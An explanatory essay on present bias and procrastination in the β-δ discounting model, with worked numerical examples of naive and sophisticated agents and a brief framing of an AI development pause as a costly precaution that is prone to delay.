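# Procrastination on costly precautions: present bias, repeated delay and the case of an AI pause

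## Present bias and tasks that cost now and pay later

Present bias is the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Economists use it to explain why people put off things they think are worth doing, like seeing a doctor or starting to save, often while sincerely meaning to start next week. Unlike a merely impatient person, who consistently cares less about the future, a present-biased person makes a plan and then no longer wants to follow it when the day comes.

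In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) illustrate this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that on February 1 virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would be apt to put the work off, even though it would then take an extra hour. They present this as an appeal to introspection. The work is the same in April as it was in February, and nobody has learned anything new about it, so the only difference is that the earlier date has arrived.

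### Two discount factors

The usual way to write such preferences down takes the textbook formula for discounting and adds one number. At every moment the agent acts so as to maximise

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(1 period ahead) + δ² × u(2 periods ahead) + δ³ × u(3 periods ahead) + …]

where u is the pleasure or pain of a single period, with pains counting as negative. The ordinary discount factor δ (delta) is the same between any two neighbouring periods: if δ is 0.99, each further period of delay takes off another one per cent. The other factor, β (beta), stands outside the bracket and marks down everything later than now by the same proportion, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. Both factors are above 0 and at most 1. If β equals 1, the formula is the textbook one again, and if β is below 1 the agent is present-biased. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey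 of the field, say that researchers typically arrive at a β well below 1 and a δ close to 1.

The formula discounts experiences, not payments. If a salary that someone fully expects arrives on Monday instead of Friday, and they have enough cash for the weekend, the delay doesn't change what they experience, so β doesn't apply. β does apply if eight hours of drudgery are moved from Friday to Monday, because the person then experiences the drudgery later.

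The table shows the discounted pain of each option in the April choice for three agents, each of whom picks the option with the smaller figure. Each hour of work counts as one unit of pain, and a period is two weeks, so February 1 is about four periods before April 1.

| Agent | Judging on February 1 | Judging on April 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, δ = 1 | April 1: 5.6; April 15: 6.4. Plans April 1 | April 1: 7; April 15: 6.4. Puts it off |
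| β = 1, δ = 0.8 | April 1: 2.9; April 15: 2.6. Plans April 15 | April 1: 7; April 15: 6.4. Keeps to April 15 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.9 | April 1: 4.6; April 15: 4.7. Plans April 1 | April 1: 7; April 15: 7.2. Keeps to April 1 |

Only the first agent changes its mind. In February both dates lie in the future, so β reduces both pains by the same proportion and cancels out of the comparison. On April 1 it reduces only the later one, and the agent postpones whenever 8β < 7, or β < 0.875. An agent with δ alone compares 7 with 8δ on every date, so it never reverses its choice, even if it chose the later date.

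Strotz (1956) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who keep reconsidering their plans will follow them only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate. For a plan to hold, he wrote, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

A very low δ is also unlikely to explain everyday delay. Someone who discounts the future by a fifth every two weeks would value a pleasure a year away at about 0.3 per cent of its worth today, and hardly anyone discounts that steeply. Crawford (2014) argues in *Now or Later* that, at any plausible yearly rate, constant discounting reduces value by almost nothing over a day or a week.

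### Costs first, or rewards first

Whether present bias makes people act too late or too soon depends on whether a task's costs or benefits come first. An immediate-cost task, such as mowing the lawn or writing a paper, has its cost in the period when the agent does it and its benefits later. An immediate-reward task, such as taking a holiday and paying the bill afterwards, has its benefits first and its cost later.

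Suppose an immediate-cost task has cost c and benefit b, and let δ = 1 for simplicity. To the agent today, doing the task now is worth βb − c, and doing it next period is worth β(b − c), because the cost is then also in the future. The second value is always larger, by (1 − β) × c. This difference is the whole temptation to wait, and it does not depend on b. Making the task more valuable therefore does not reduce the temptation unless it also increases the loss from delay.

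In Crawford's example, exercise takes effort valued at 6 on the day and brings benefits of 8 later, and the person has a β of one half. Exercising today is worth ½ × 8 − 6 = −2, so the person doesn't do it. Exercising tomorrow seems worth ½ × (8 − 6) = +1, so they plan to do it then. When tomorrow comes, exercising that day is worth −2, and they put it off again.

When rewards are immediate, the same β leads people to act too early, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call "preproperation", an old word they revived. Whether an activity is immediately rewarding depends on how the person experiences it. Ericson and Laibson point out that someone who greatly enjoys the physical sensation of exercise would, by this model, exercise too much.

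### What the agent can choose, and what it expects

In the theory's basic model, a person can either do the task in the current period or wait. A person who waits faces the same choice in the next period, and cannot commit today to what they will do then. Economists therefore treat the person as a series of selves, each in control for one period and each with the same bias towards its own present.

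This restriction matters because if the worker in the April example could sign something binding in February, the work would get done on April 1 and there would be no puzzle. People do sometimes find ways to bind themselves. Strotz collected several, including his own habit of taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought such devices were not more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and binding themselves would make it harder to adapt. He also described a strategy for people without a binding device, "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

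Both strategies require the agent to see its own bias coming, and agents differ in how well they do so. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, write β̂ (beta-hat) for the β that an agent expects to have in future:

- A *naive agent* has present bias now but believes it will have none later, so β̂ = 1.
- A *sophisticated agent* correctly predicts that its bias will continue, so β̂ = β.
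- A *partially naive agent* expects some future bias but less than it will have, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

If all three agents have a true β of 0.8 in the April example, then in February they all want to work on April 1. The naive agent is sure that it will, while the sophisticated agent knows that it won't. The partially naive agent underestimates its bias, but this mistake does damage only when it changes the agent's prediction. With a β̂ of 0.9, the agent imagines itself on April 1 weighing 7 against 7.2, and wrongly expects to get the work done. With a β̂ of 0.85, it imagines weighing 7 against 6.8, and correctly expects to put the work off.

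Real people are probably only partly aware of their future self-control problems. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that some people pay for alcohol clinics and other restraints on themselves, which a fully naive person would see no reason to do. But some smokers fail to quit today while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow, which suggests naivety.

### Procrastination and its look-alikes

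Calling a delay procrastination requires a standard for when the agent should have acted. The usual standard is long-run utility, the value of a course of action with β set to 1. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin define procrastination as waiting when the agent's long-run preferences favor acting. By this definition, the present-biased worker procrastinates on April 1, because anyone who weighs the two dates equally prefers seven hours of pain to eight.

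The case for favouring the long-run view is open to argument. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that welfare comparisons are awkward in principle when a person's preferences at different times conflict. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" already implies a mistake, and Crawford mentions economists who think it wrong to override the present self even if it is biased. Strotz offers perhaps the best defence. He would trust a person's judgement about how to divide saving and spending over a lifetime if the period in question started a couple of years from now, because the person would then have nothing to gain today from the choice.

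Plain impatience can look exactly like procrastination to an observer. On April 1, the first two agents in the table both compare 7 with 6.4 and put the work off. Only their February answers distinguish them, because the impatient agent said April 15 from the start. Both agents have β × δ = 0.8, and the same difficulty arises in statistical work. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which studies sophisticated agents, finds that the product βδ can be estimated precisely from data, but β and δ separately much less precisely.

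Some tasks go undone because they are not worth doing. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin call a task "β-worthwhile" if the agent, even with its present bias, would rather do it now than never. With δ at 1, this means that βb is at least c. Crawford's exercise is not β-worthwhile, since half of 8 is less than 6. If the benefit rises to 14, it is: exercising now is worth +1, which is better than never exercising, but exercising tomorrow looks worth +4, so Crawford prefers to wait. In a model without a deadline, O'Donoghue and Rabin use the word procrastination only for never doing a β-worthwhile task.

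This is stricter than the 1999 definition. The exercise that costs 6 and brings 8 is worth doing by long-run utility, so skipping it counts as procrastination under the 1999 definition but not under this one. The advantage of the stricter test is that the agent cannot reply that it never wanted to do the task. From here on, a "worthwhile task" means one that passes the stricter test.

People can also have a good reason to wait. Suppose new software will cut the job to six hours if it is done on April 15. Everyone should wait, and someone with no present bias would have said so in February. Or suppose there is an even chance that the boss will cancel the job on April 10. Waiting then means four hours of work on average instead of seven. New information can also change what a perfectly consistent person does on the day, as Crawford notes, but it does not change how they rank plans such as "work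 on April 1 unless the boss says otherwise by then".

A present-biased agent can have a good reason to wait and still wait too readily. With a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1, the April worker will put off seven hours of work if doing it later takes less than 8.75 hours. The delay is sensible if the later work takes less than seven hours, and it is procrastination if it takes between seven and 8.75. Above 8.75 hours, even this worker does the work at once.

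It is hard to tell these cases apart from behaviour alone. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study an agent with a deadline whose net benefit from doing the task varies at random from period to period. They show that the chance that an agent who has not yet finished will do so in a given period rises as the deadline approaches, and that whatever β and δ one assumes, some pattern of varying benefits will fit any data of this rising shape. A last-minute rush therefore doesn't prove present bias, because the same people might have been waiting for a day when the net benefit was higher. Telling the two apart requires more evidence, such as a record of what people planned when both possible dates for the task were still in the future.

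### Where the idea comes from

Strotz gave the first formal account in the 1950s and named the "mañana effect", people's tendency to keep putting off until tomorrow the unpleasant things they want to have done. Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced the β-δ formula in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to model generations that each favour themselves over their successors. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) described how repeated small delays can add up to a large loss. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied the β-δ formula to the conflict within one person and called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates the hyperbola-like discount curves that psychologists had drawn from experiments on animals and people.

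People in Akerlof's model do not foresee their own reversals, while people in Laibson's do. O'Donoghue and Rabin criticized earlier writers for choosing one assumption or the other without arguing for it, and in 1999 they analyzed both side by side. The formula is still in regular use. For example, *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), which studies how biased borrowers fare in loan markets, treats the fully naive agent as a limiting case of its model.

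Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, objects that the theory of successive selves treats people as quick, effortless calculators. He argues that the evidence better fits a model in which fast impulses compete with slow deliberation. He accepts that present bias is real, though, and calls it a major factor in humanity's inadequate response to global warming.

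An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or marked slowing in the development of more capable AI systems. It looks like an immediate-cost task because the lost growth is felt at once and any gain in safety comes later. A government or company that plans to pause next year is also in the position of the April worker in February, since it cannot easily bind whoever is in charge then.

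## How a naive agent postpones a worthwhile task for ever

Akerlof built his 1991 model on a chore of his own. While he was spending a year in India, his friend Joseph Stiglitz visited and had to leave a box of clothes behind because of limits on hand luggage. Akerlof was to post it to the United States. He expected this to take a full day's work, because such transactions were slow in India and he was, by his own account, inept at them. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send the box the next morning. A few months before he left India, he instead put it in the shipment of another friend, who was going home when he was.

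In the model, posting the box costs c, the value of a day's work, and each day that Stiglitz has his clothes is worth x. On the last day, T, the box can be sent for nothing. Akerlof saw no reason to discount Stiglitz's use of the clothes, but what he would have to give up to post the box seemed pressing if he did it today and vague if he did it several days later. He therefore overvalued the cost of acting today. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, write b for the factor by which today's cost is multiplied. Posting the box today then feels like a cost of b × c, while posting it tomorrow feels like a cost of c plus x, for one more day without the clothes. The agent waits whenever (b − 1) × c is greater than x. Since b is 1/β, this is the β-δ model again, with a naive agent and a δ of 1.

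In an invented example, the day's work is worth 100, a day's use of the clothes is worth 1, and β is 0.8, so b is 1.25. Waiting until tomorrow saves a felt cost of 25 and loses 1. Akerlof would rather wait 24 days than post the box today, but he thinks he is waiting for only one. Every day for nearly nine months, he sincerely plans to post it the next day. From day 265, the clothes have at most 100 days of use left before the free trip, which no longer exceeds the cost of posting, so even an unbiased person would wait for the trip. (In general this date is T − c/x.) Posting the box on the first day would have gained 365 − 100 = 265, and waiting for the free trip gained nothing.

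Akerlof's own account counts against the idea that he was sensibly waiting for a traveller with room in a suitcase. Someone waiting for a traveller plans to wait, whereas Akerlof planned every morning to go to the post office the next day. His recollection of a single box is useful because it describes the mechanism so exactly, but it is weak evidence of how common the mechanism is.

### Four Saturdays

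O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* adds a deadline and a cost that rises as the deadline approaches. Someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday must skip one film to write a work report due within four weeks. The cinema is showing a mediocre film this week, a good one next week, a great one the week after, and the best of all, a film with Johnny Depp, in the fourth week. Missing these films costs 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person gives up, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

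An agent without present bias writes the report in week 1, at a cost of 3. The table is for a naive agent with a β of one half.

| Saturday | Cost of writing tonight | Cost of writing next Saturday, as it feels tonight | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Sees the mediocre film, plans to write in week 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Sees the good film, plans to write in week 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Sees the great film, plans to write in week 4 |
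| 4 | 13 | No Saturdays left | Writes the report and misses the best film |

The naive agent pays more than four times what it needed to pay. In week 1 it never chose between a cost of 3 and a cost of 13. It chose between 3 tonight and what felt like 2.5 next week. Had it known that the real alternative was week 4, it would have compared 3 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and stayed at home to write. So the present bias alone doesn't produce the long delay. The agent also has to be wrong about what it will do next Saturday. (A sophisticated agent with the same β writes the report in week 2.)

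With a constant reward, the naive agent waits whenever next week's cost is less than 1/β times this week's. An agent with a β of one half therefore waits if the cost will less than double, and here it rises by only 60 to 67 per cent a week. Any agent with a β below 0.6 waits until week 4, while one with a β of 0.6 or more writes the report in week 1. Lowering β from 0.61 to 0.59 thus raises the cost the agent bears from 3 to 13. No β leads the agent to write the report in week 2 or 3, because an agent who waits in week 1 also waits in both of those weeks.

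The harm from delay grows with the number of Saturdays. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture slides by Sarver (2024), describes a task whose cost grows by half each period, over any number of periods. A naive agent with a β of one half always waits until the last period. With ten periods, the cost it finally incurs is about 38 times the cost it first declined.

### Taking the deadline away

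In the film example, the agent does write the report, because by week 4 there is no other choice. The model in *Choice and Procrastination* has no last period. A task costs c in the period when the agent does it and yields v in every period afterwards. The agent can do it once, in any period, or never. Insulating a draughty house is roughly like this: it takes one miserable week and then lowers the bills for as long as the house stands.

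A payment of v in every period from the next one onwards is worth δv/(1 − δ) today, before β comes in, because δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ). To the agent in the current period, the options are therefore worth:

- Doing the task now: βδv/(1 − δ) − c
- Doing it next period: βδ × [δv/(1 − δ) − c]
- Never doing it: 0

The task is worthwhile, in the strict sense that the agent would rather do it now than never, if the value of doing it now is above zero. Rearranged, this is

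v/c > (1 − δ)/(βδ).

But a naive agent does not compare now with never. It expects to be free of its bias by next period, and an unbiased agent would do such a task at its first opportunity. So the naive agent compares now with next period. When one value is subtracted from the other, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is that the agent acts now only if βδv is at least (1 − βδ) × c. The term βδv is what a delay of one period loses, namely a single payment of v as it looks from today. The term (1 − βδ) × c is what the delay saves, namely the difference between paying c today and the smaller pain of expecting to pay it next period. In terms of v/c, as O'Donoghue and Rabin put it, a fully naive agent does the task only if

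v/c ≥ (1 − βδ)/(βδ).

This threshold is higher than the one for being worthwhile. If v/c lies between the two, the agent prefers doing the task now to never doing it, but prefers doing it next period to doing it now. The agent faces the same comparison when next period comes, so it waits again. The gap between the two thresholds is (1 − β)/β, whatever the value of δ. When β is 1, the gap is zero, so an impatient agent without present bias either does the task at once or never wanted to do it.

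Take a task with c = 100 and v = 10, and an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99. The task's total benefit matches c after about ten periods and keeps growing after that. Doing it now is worth 0.8 × 990 − 100 = 692. Doing it next period is worth 0.792 × (990 − 100), or about 705, so the agent waits to gain 13 units. Next period it faces the same comparison and waits again, and so on without end. It never does the task and ends with 0, far less than it would have gained by acting at once or one period later.

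The next table keeps everything else the same and changes the benefit per period.

| v | Doing it now | Doing it next period | What happens | Long-run value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20.8 | −0.8 | Never done, and not worth doing | 0 |
| 10 | 692 | 704.9 | Put off for ever | 890 |
| 26 | 1,959.2 | 1,959.4 | Put off for ever | 2,474 |
| 27 | 2,038.4 | 2,037.8 | Done at once | 0 |

With these values of β and δ, the task is worthwhile once v is above about 1.26, but the agent does it only once v reaches about 26.3. When v is 26, the agent forgoes a benefit 26 times as large as the effort required, because delaying that effort seems to save about two tenths of it.

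### What one short delay loses

A naive agent puts off a task with a cost of 100 and a benefit worth 990 because it expects to do the task next period. It therefore expects to receive nearly all of the benefit even if it waits, and to lose only one payment through the delay. That payment is worth 7.9 today, while the delay saves 20.8.

Making the agent more patient therefore increases the total benefit but barely reduces the gain from waiting. If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the long-run value of the benefits goes up tenfold, from 990 to 9,990. Doing the task now is then worth 7,892 and doing it next period 7,904, so the agent still waits. The gain from waiting is 12, compared with 13 when δ was 0.99. However patient this agent becomes, it won't do the task unless v is more than a quarter of c.

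The agent may do one task at once and postpone another, even if both are worth the same to the present self. Suppose another task costs only 10 and brings 8.86 a period. Doing it now is worth 692, the same as doing the task that costs 100 and brings 10 a period. But delaying it saves about 2 and loses about 7, so the agent does it straight away. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that, however large a task's long-run net benefit, the agent will put it off if the cost is large enough compared with the benefit of a single period.

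Higher stakes do have some effect. Raising v increases the loss from a delay, and when there is only one task, a larger v or a higher δ can only make a naive agent more likely to do a worthwhile task. This changes when the agent can choose among tasks of different sizes. But an enormous total benefit does not mean that nobody would put the task off.

Whether the agent ever acts depends heavily on how often it gets to decide. Suppose the periods above are months. If the agent could start the task only once a year, declining today would lose a whole year of benefits. Doing the task now would still be worth 692 and waiting a year about 631, so the agent would act at once. If it could start on any day, declining would lose a third of a unit of benefit and save about 20 units of felt cost. The benefit would then have to be about 750 a month for the agent to do the task, compared with 26.3 when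 it decides monthly. As the periods shrink further, the loss from one more delay falls towards zero while the saving stays near 20, so a naive agent facing constant costs would never do anything unpleasant.

The model's result depends on how long "now" lasts, which the β-δ formula does not specify. An agent for whom "now" means today will behave very differently from one for whom it means this quarter, even if both have the same β. Anyone who applies the model to a real decision has to specify how long the cost feels immediate and when the next chance to act will come.

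The same arithmetic explains why a temporary cut in cost can get the agent to act when a permanent cut of the same size can't. Suppose that, for one month only, the cost of the task that yields 10 a month falls from 100 to 87. Doing it now is then worth 705.0, slightly more than the 704.9 the agent expects from doing it next month at the full cost, so it acts. If the cost falls to 87 permanently, doing the task next month also costs less, and the agent goes on waiting. A permanent cut has to bring the cost down to about 38 before the agent acts.

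### How literally to take "for ever"

O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artefact of their simple model. Real people face deadlines and may learn. Someone who has planned to do a task next month for thirty months running might notice the pattern, see that the plan is worthless and do the task now. The agent in the model never does this, because it still expects to have no present bias next period even though all its past predictions about itself were wrong.

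O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people learn something about their own procrastination, but doubt that they learn quickly or apply what they learn in one area to another. For example, people know they tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish projects, yet they are still too optimistic about the current one. Akerlof had more than two hundred mornings to learn that he kept putting off sending the box. His case fits their view but is weak evidence for it, since he might have learned faster if the box had been his own.

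Costs also vary from period to period, which the model leaves out. A free afternoon or a friend's offer to take the parcel can lower the cost, and in the example above a drop of 13 per cent was enough to make the agent act. "For ever" is better read as "until something changes that the agent did not plan". The model doesn't predict how long that takes, but it does imply that the passing of time alone doesn't make a naive agent readier to act.

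### Small losses that add up

Measured by long-run utility, which sets β to 1, doing the task (c = 100) at once is worth 990 − 100 = 890, and doing it one period later is worth 881.1. A single delay therefore reduces utility by 8.9, which is less than a tenth of the effort the task takes and hardly a serious mistake. The loss grows to about 26 after three periods and about 101 after twelve, which is more than the effort of the task itself. If the agent never acts, the loss is 890. Similarly, each of Akerlof's choices about his box was close to the best one available, but he repeated the error at the next choice.

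O'Donoghue and Rabin measure harm by dividing the long-run loss by the cost of the task that would have been best. They call a loss "small" if it is below (1 − β)/β, because that is the most an agent can lose by giving in to present bias once. For this agent, whose β is 0.8, the limit is 0.25. The agent will accept a cost of up to 125 later to avoid a cost of 100 now, and so loses at most a quarter of the original cost. In the example the loss is 8.9 times the cost, or about 36 times the limit for a single lapse. The agent can lose this much only through a long run of lapses, believing each time that it will be the last.

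The loss also has no upper bound. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that for any degree of naivety and any number, there is a task on which the agent procrastinates and loses more than that number times the task's cost. For example, with a δ of 0.999, the same task brings a loss of 9,890, or 98.9 times the cost, and the loss grows further as δ approaches 1.

This proof is less alarming than it sounds, since it lets the value of the task grow without limit. An endless stream of benefits is worth almost any amount to a sufficiently patient agent, so missing it can cost almost any amount. A result in *Doing It Now or Later* avoids the difficulty by capping all costs and rewards at some amount X. In that model the task must get done by the last period, so the worst conceivable outcome is to pay X for nothing when one could have had X for nothing, a loss of 2X. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any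 β below 1, however close to 1, there are situations in which a naive agent loses practically the full 2X. (For a sophisticated agent, the largest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.)

Sarver gives a recipe for such a situation. For example, let X be 100 and β be 0.99, a slight bias that makes the agent discount everything later than now by 1 per cent. At first the task costs 1 and brings a reward of 100. The cost then rises by 1 per cent each period. The agent waits as long as next period's cost is less than 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, times today's, so it keeps waiting, and after 463 periods the cost has reached 100. From then on the cost stays the same and the reward falls by 1 each period. The agent will accept a fall of up to 1.01 to avoid paying 100 today, so it waits another hundred periods. In the last one it pays 100 and gets nothing. It ends with a net loss of 100 when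 it could have had a net gain of 99, so it has lost 199 out of a possible 200. If each period is a day, this takes about a year and a half.

Readers are unlikely to meet exactly this situation, because the example is designed so that things get worse at just the speed a slightly biased agent will tolerate. If the cost rose by 2 per cent a period instead, the same agent would do the task on the first day. O'Donoghue and Rabin advise against taking such extreme results too literally. In the model without a deadline, too, a slight bias does damage only within a narrow range. With β and δ both at 0.99 and a cost of 100, the agent delays for ever only if v is between about 1.02 and 2.03. Anyone whose β is above about 0.92 immediately does the task that yields 10 a period. A small present bias is therefore dangerous only when each delay does very little harm and the agent can go on delaying for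 a very long time.

Results from computer science support this. Kleinberg and Oren represent a project as a network in which each link is a step with a cost, and study the ratio of the total cost a naive agent incurs to the lowest possible cost. They show that, roughly speaking, any project with a very high ratio must contain a large copy of Akerlof's parcel problem. *Inconsistent Planning* (2021), which uses the same model, notes that adding more days of procrastination can make the ratio arbitrarily large. With the invented numbers in the parcel example, an agent that must post the box itself within a year would incur a total cost of 465 by posting it on the last day and 101 by posting it on the first, a ratio of 4.6. With a two-year deadline, the ratio would be 8.2. In these models, an agent that is bound to finish can therefore do very badly only if it has a long series of chances to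 put off the same thing.

### Who is to say that the agent is worse off?

All these losses are measured in long-run utility. O'Donoghue and Rabin define it from the viewpoint of a period 0, which they admit is fictitious, before anything happens. In that period the person has no decision to make and gives all later periods equal weight (in a model where δ is 1). Since nobody ever occupies this viewpoint, it is unclear why its weighting should take priority over the preferences of the person who has to do the work.

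Some economists avoid having to decide which period's self is right by using the Pareto criterion, which they borrow from comparisons of different people's interests. They treat each period's self as a separate person, and count one course of action as better than another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other.

Endless delay is worse than acting even by the Pareto criterion. In the c = 100 example, the self in period 1 values doing the task now at 692 and never doing it at 0. If that self had acted, every later self would receive the remaining benefits without bearing the cost, which is worth 802 rather than 0, so they would all prefer that the task had been done in period 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in general, never acting is worse by the Pareto criterion exactly when the task is worthwhile in the strict sense. The delay in the film example is also worse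 for every self. The self in week 1 prefers writing the report that evening, at a cost of 3, to writing it in week 4, at a felt cost of 6.5, and every later self would prefer that the report were already written. Sarver notes that in his own recipe, too, all the selves agree that the first period is better than the last. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, tells students that naive agents with an onerous task of this kind do badly "under essentially any measure of bad".

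The Pareto criterion can't rank two options, however, when even one self disagrees. Writing the report in week 2 costs 5 instead of 3, yet the criterion doesn't rank it below writing it in week 1, because the week 1 self prefers to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the criterion too strong for this reason. In their example, one task costs nothing and yields 1 in every period, while another costs a trillion and yields 1.01. Unless δ is extremely close to 1, doing the expensive task would be absurd, but the later selves prefer it because they get the extra 0.01 without bearing the cost. The criterion therefore doesn't rank the free task above the expensive one. This holds even for an agent with no present bias, so the fault lies in the criterion. Economists would not let one person's trivial loss rule out an enormous gain for everyone else, and O'Donoghue and Rabin see no reason to be stricter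 about the selves of one person.

The positive case for the long-run view is that present bias recurs every day. Each self gives extra weight only to its own period and weighs all later periods as an unbiased agent would. Removing that extra weight from every self leaves the view from period 0. This is a reasonable argument, but it won't convince someone who thinks the extra weight is legitimate, because it counts the views of selves that don't have to do the work today against the objection of the one that does.

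Akerlof treats the extra weight on today's cost as a kind of illusion, much as one acquaintance's vivid story about a bad car can outweigh the repair records of thousands. In his view, people who procrastinate are not maximising their "true" utility, so their choice to wait doesn't show that they preferred waiting. He concludes that limits on choice can make people better off, and that compulsory pensions may be superior to voluntary saving. If he is right about the illusion, the present self is making a mistake and its choice has no special authority. But the model can't establish that he is right, because a day at the post office may really be worse when it is today, and the same β would describe that preference equally well. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, describes present bias as a bias "(only) relative to" the standard model with constant discounting. The slides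 also suggest that present bias may justify some coercive policies, but departure from a chosen benchmark is a weak justification for coercion.

Fischer (1999) argues in *Read This Paper Even Later* that regretting past choices doesn't prove a self-control problem, but that wishing one's own expected future were different does. That seems right about regret, since almost anyone who has already enjoyed a benefit would like to escape its drawbacks. But her test works poorly for naive agents. A naive agent expects to do next period just what it now wants itself to do, so it never wishes its expected future were different, even when it is ruining itself. Evidence of harm to such an agent has to come from comparing its plans with what it then did.

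If the agent is naive, the objection about authority has a better reply, which doesn't depend on which self is in charge. In period 1 the agent gave up something it valued at 692 because it expected 705, and it got 0. Even if we accept the present self's preferences entirely, bias included, this was a mistake, like turning down a good job for a better offer that doesn't exist. The agent wrongly predicted its own behaviour, and with a correct prediction the same preferences would have led it to choose differently.

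The reply covers most cases in which a naive agent never acts, but not those in which the task is barely worth doing. Suppose c = 100, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 and v is only 1.1, so that the task is worth 8.9 by long-run utility. To the present self, doing it now is worth −12.9 and doing it next period looks worth +7, so the agent keeps planning to do it and never does. Even if the agent knew it would never do the task, it would prefer that to doing it now. The standards disagree in this case. Never acting is a loss of 8.9 by long-run utility but not a mistake by the Pareto criterion, and someone who sides with the present self can say that the agent lost only a pleasant expectation. This defence works only when v is between about 1.01 and 1.26. From there up to 26.3, an agent that never acts does worse even by the preferences it had on the day it first decided to wait.

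## Why an agent that foresees its own bias acts sooner

In the film example, the naive agent misses the best film because every Saturday it wrongly expects to write the report a week later. A sophisticated agent with the same β of one half finds the mediocre film just as tempting, but it correctly predicts what it will do on later Saturdays. It can work this out by starting from the last one:

- *Week 4.* No Saturdays are left, so it would write the report, at a cost of 13.
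- *Week 3.* Writing would cost 8, and waiting would feel like half of 13, or 6.5. It would wait.
- *Week 2.* Writing would cost 5. The agent knows that it wouldn't write in week 3, so the alternative is week 4, which would feel like 6.5. It would write.
- *Week 1.* Writing costs 3, and waiting until week 2 feels like 2.5. It waits.

The agent therefore sees the mediocre film in week 1 and writes the report in week 2, as it planned, at a cost of 5. It still procrastinates, because by long-run utility it should have written the report in week 1, but it wastes only 2, compared with the naive agent's 10. Both agents are equally biased, but they differ in what they expect to happen if they wait. In week 2 the naive agent expects to write the report in week 3, so it compares 5 with a felt cost of 4. The sophisticated agent knows it would delay again in week 3, so it compares 5 with 6.5, the felt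 cost of writing the report after that.

A stronger bias can even make a sophisticated agent act sooner. With a β of 0.3, the agent would put the report off in both week 2 and week 3, since week 4 would feel like a cost of only 3.9. In week 1 it therefore has to choose between 3 now and a felt 3.9 in week 4, and it writes the report at once. (With a β of 0.2, week 4 feels like 2.6, and it waits until the end.)

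O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when an agent must do a task exactly once, a sophisticated agent, which foresees its own bias, never does it later than a naive agent, which has the same preferences but doesn't foresee the bias. The naive agent acts today only if that seems better than acting on any later date. Acting today is then also better than acting on the later date when the sophisticated agent expects it would otherwise act, so the sophisticated agent acts today too. If the task's costs are immediate, the sophisticated agent's long-run utility is also never lower than the naive agent's.

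A sophisticated agent's largest possible loss is also much smaller. If no cost or reward exceeds X, the agent loses at most (1 − β)/β times X. In the earlier example, where X was 100 and β was 0.99, the naive agent lost 199. A sophisticated agent could lose at most about 1, because it decides to delay only once, knowing when it will act instead.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extends this to projects of any length that the agent must finish. It shows that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible cost. With a β of 0.8, its cost is at most 25 per cent above the minimum, however long the project is, whereas a naive agent's excess cost can grow exponentially with the size of the project.

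### Acting earlier than an unbiased agent

Sometimes a sophisticated agent acts too early, even though the cost of the task is immediate. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, an agent must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be better if the agent spends a whole day on it, but the sport on television also improves over the weekend, from professional basketball to college football to professional football. The agent's β is again one half.

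| Day | Reward | Cost | Long-run value | Value if written that day, as felt on the day | Value as felt on an earlier day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 | – |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 | −4 | 2.5 |

An unbiased agent writes the paper on Saturday. On Friday the sophisticated agent would also like to write it on Saturday, which feels worth 5, rather than that night, which feels worth 3. But it knows that when Saturday comes, writing that day will feel worth 1 and writing on Sunday 2.5, so it would put the paper off. That leaves it choosing on Friday between writing that night, worth 3, and writing on Sunday, worth 2.5. It misses the basketball and writes the paper that night. The naive agent waits on both Friday and Saturday and writes the paper on Sunday.

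O'Donoghue and Rabin call the sophisticated agent's behaviour "preemptive overcontrol". The sophisticated agent loses 1 compared with the ideal day, while the naive agent loses 5. Finishing early therefore doesn't show that an agent is unbiased.

If we remove single days from this example, the agents differ in a way that an observer could use. The table shows when each agent writes the paper if only some of the days are available.

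| Days available | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friday and Sunday | Friday | Friday |
| Friday and Saturday | Saturday | Saturday |
| All three | Sunday | Friday |

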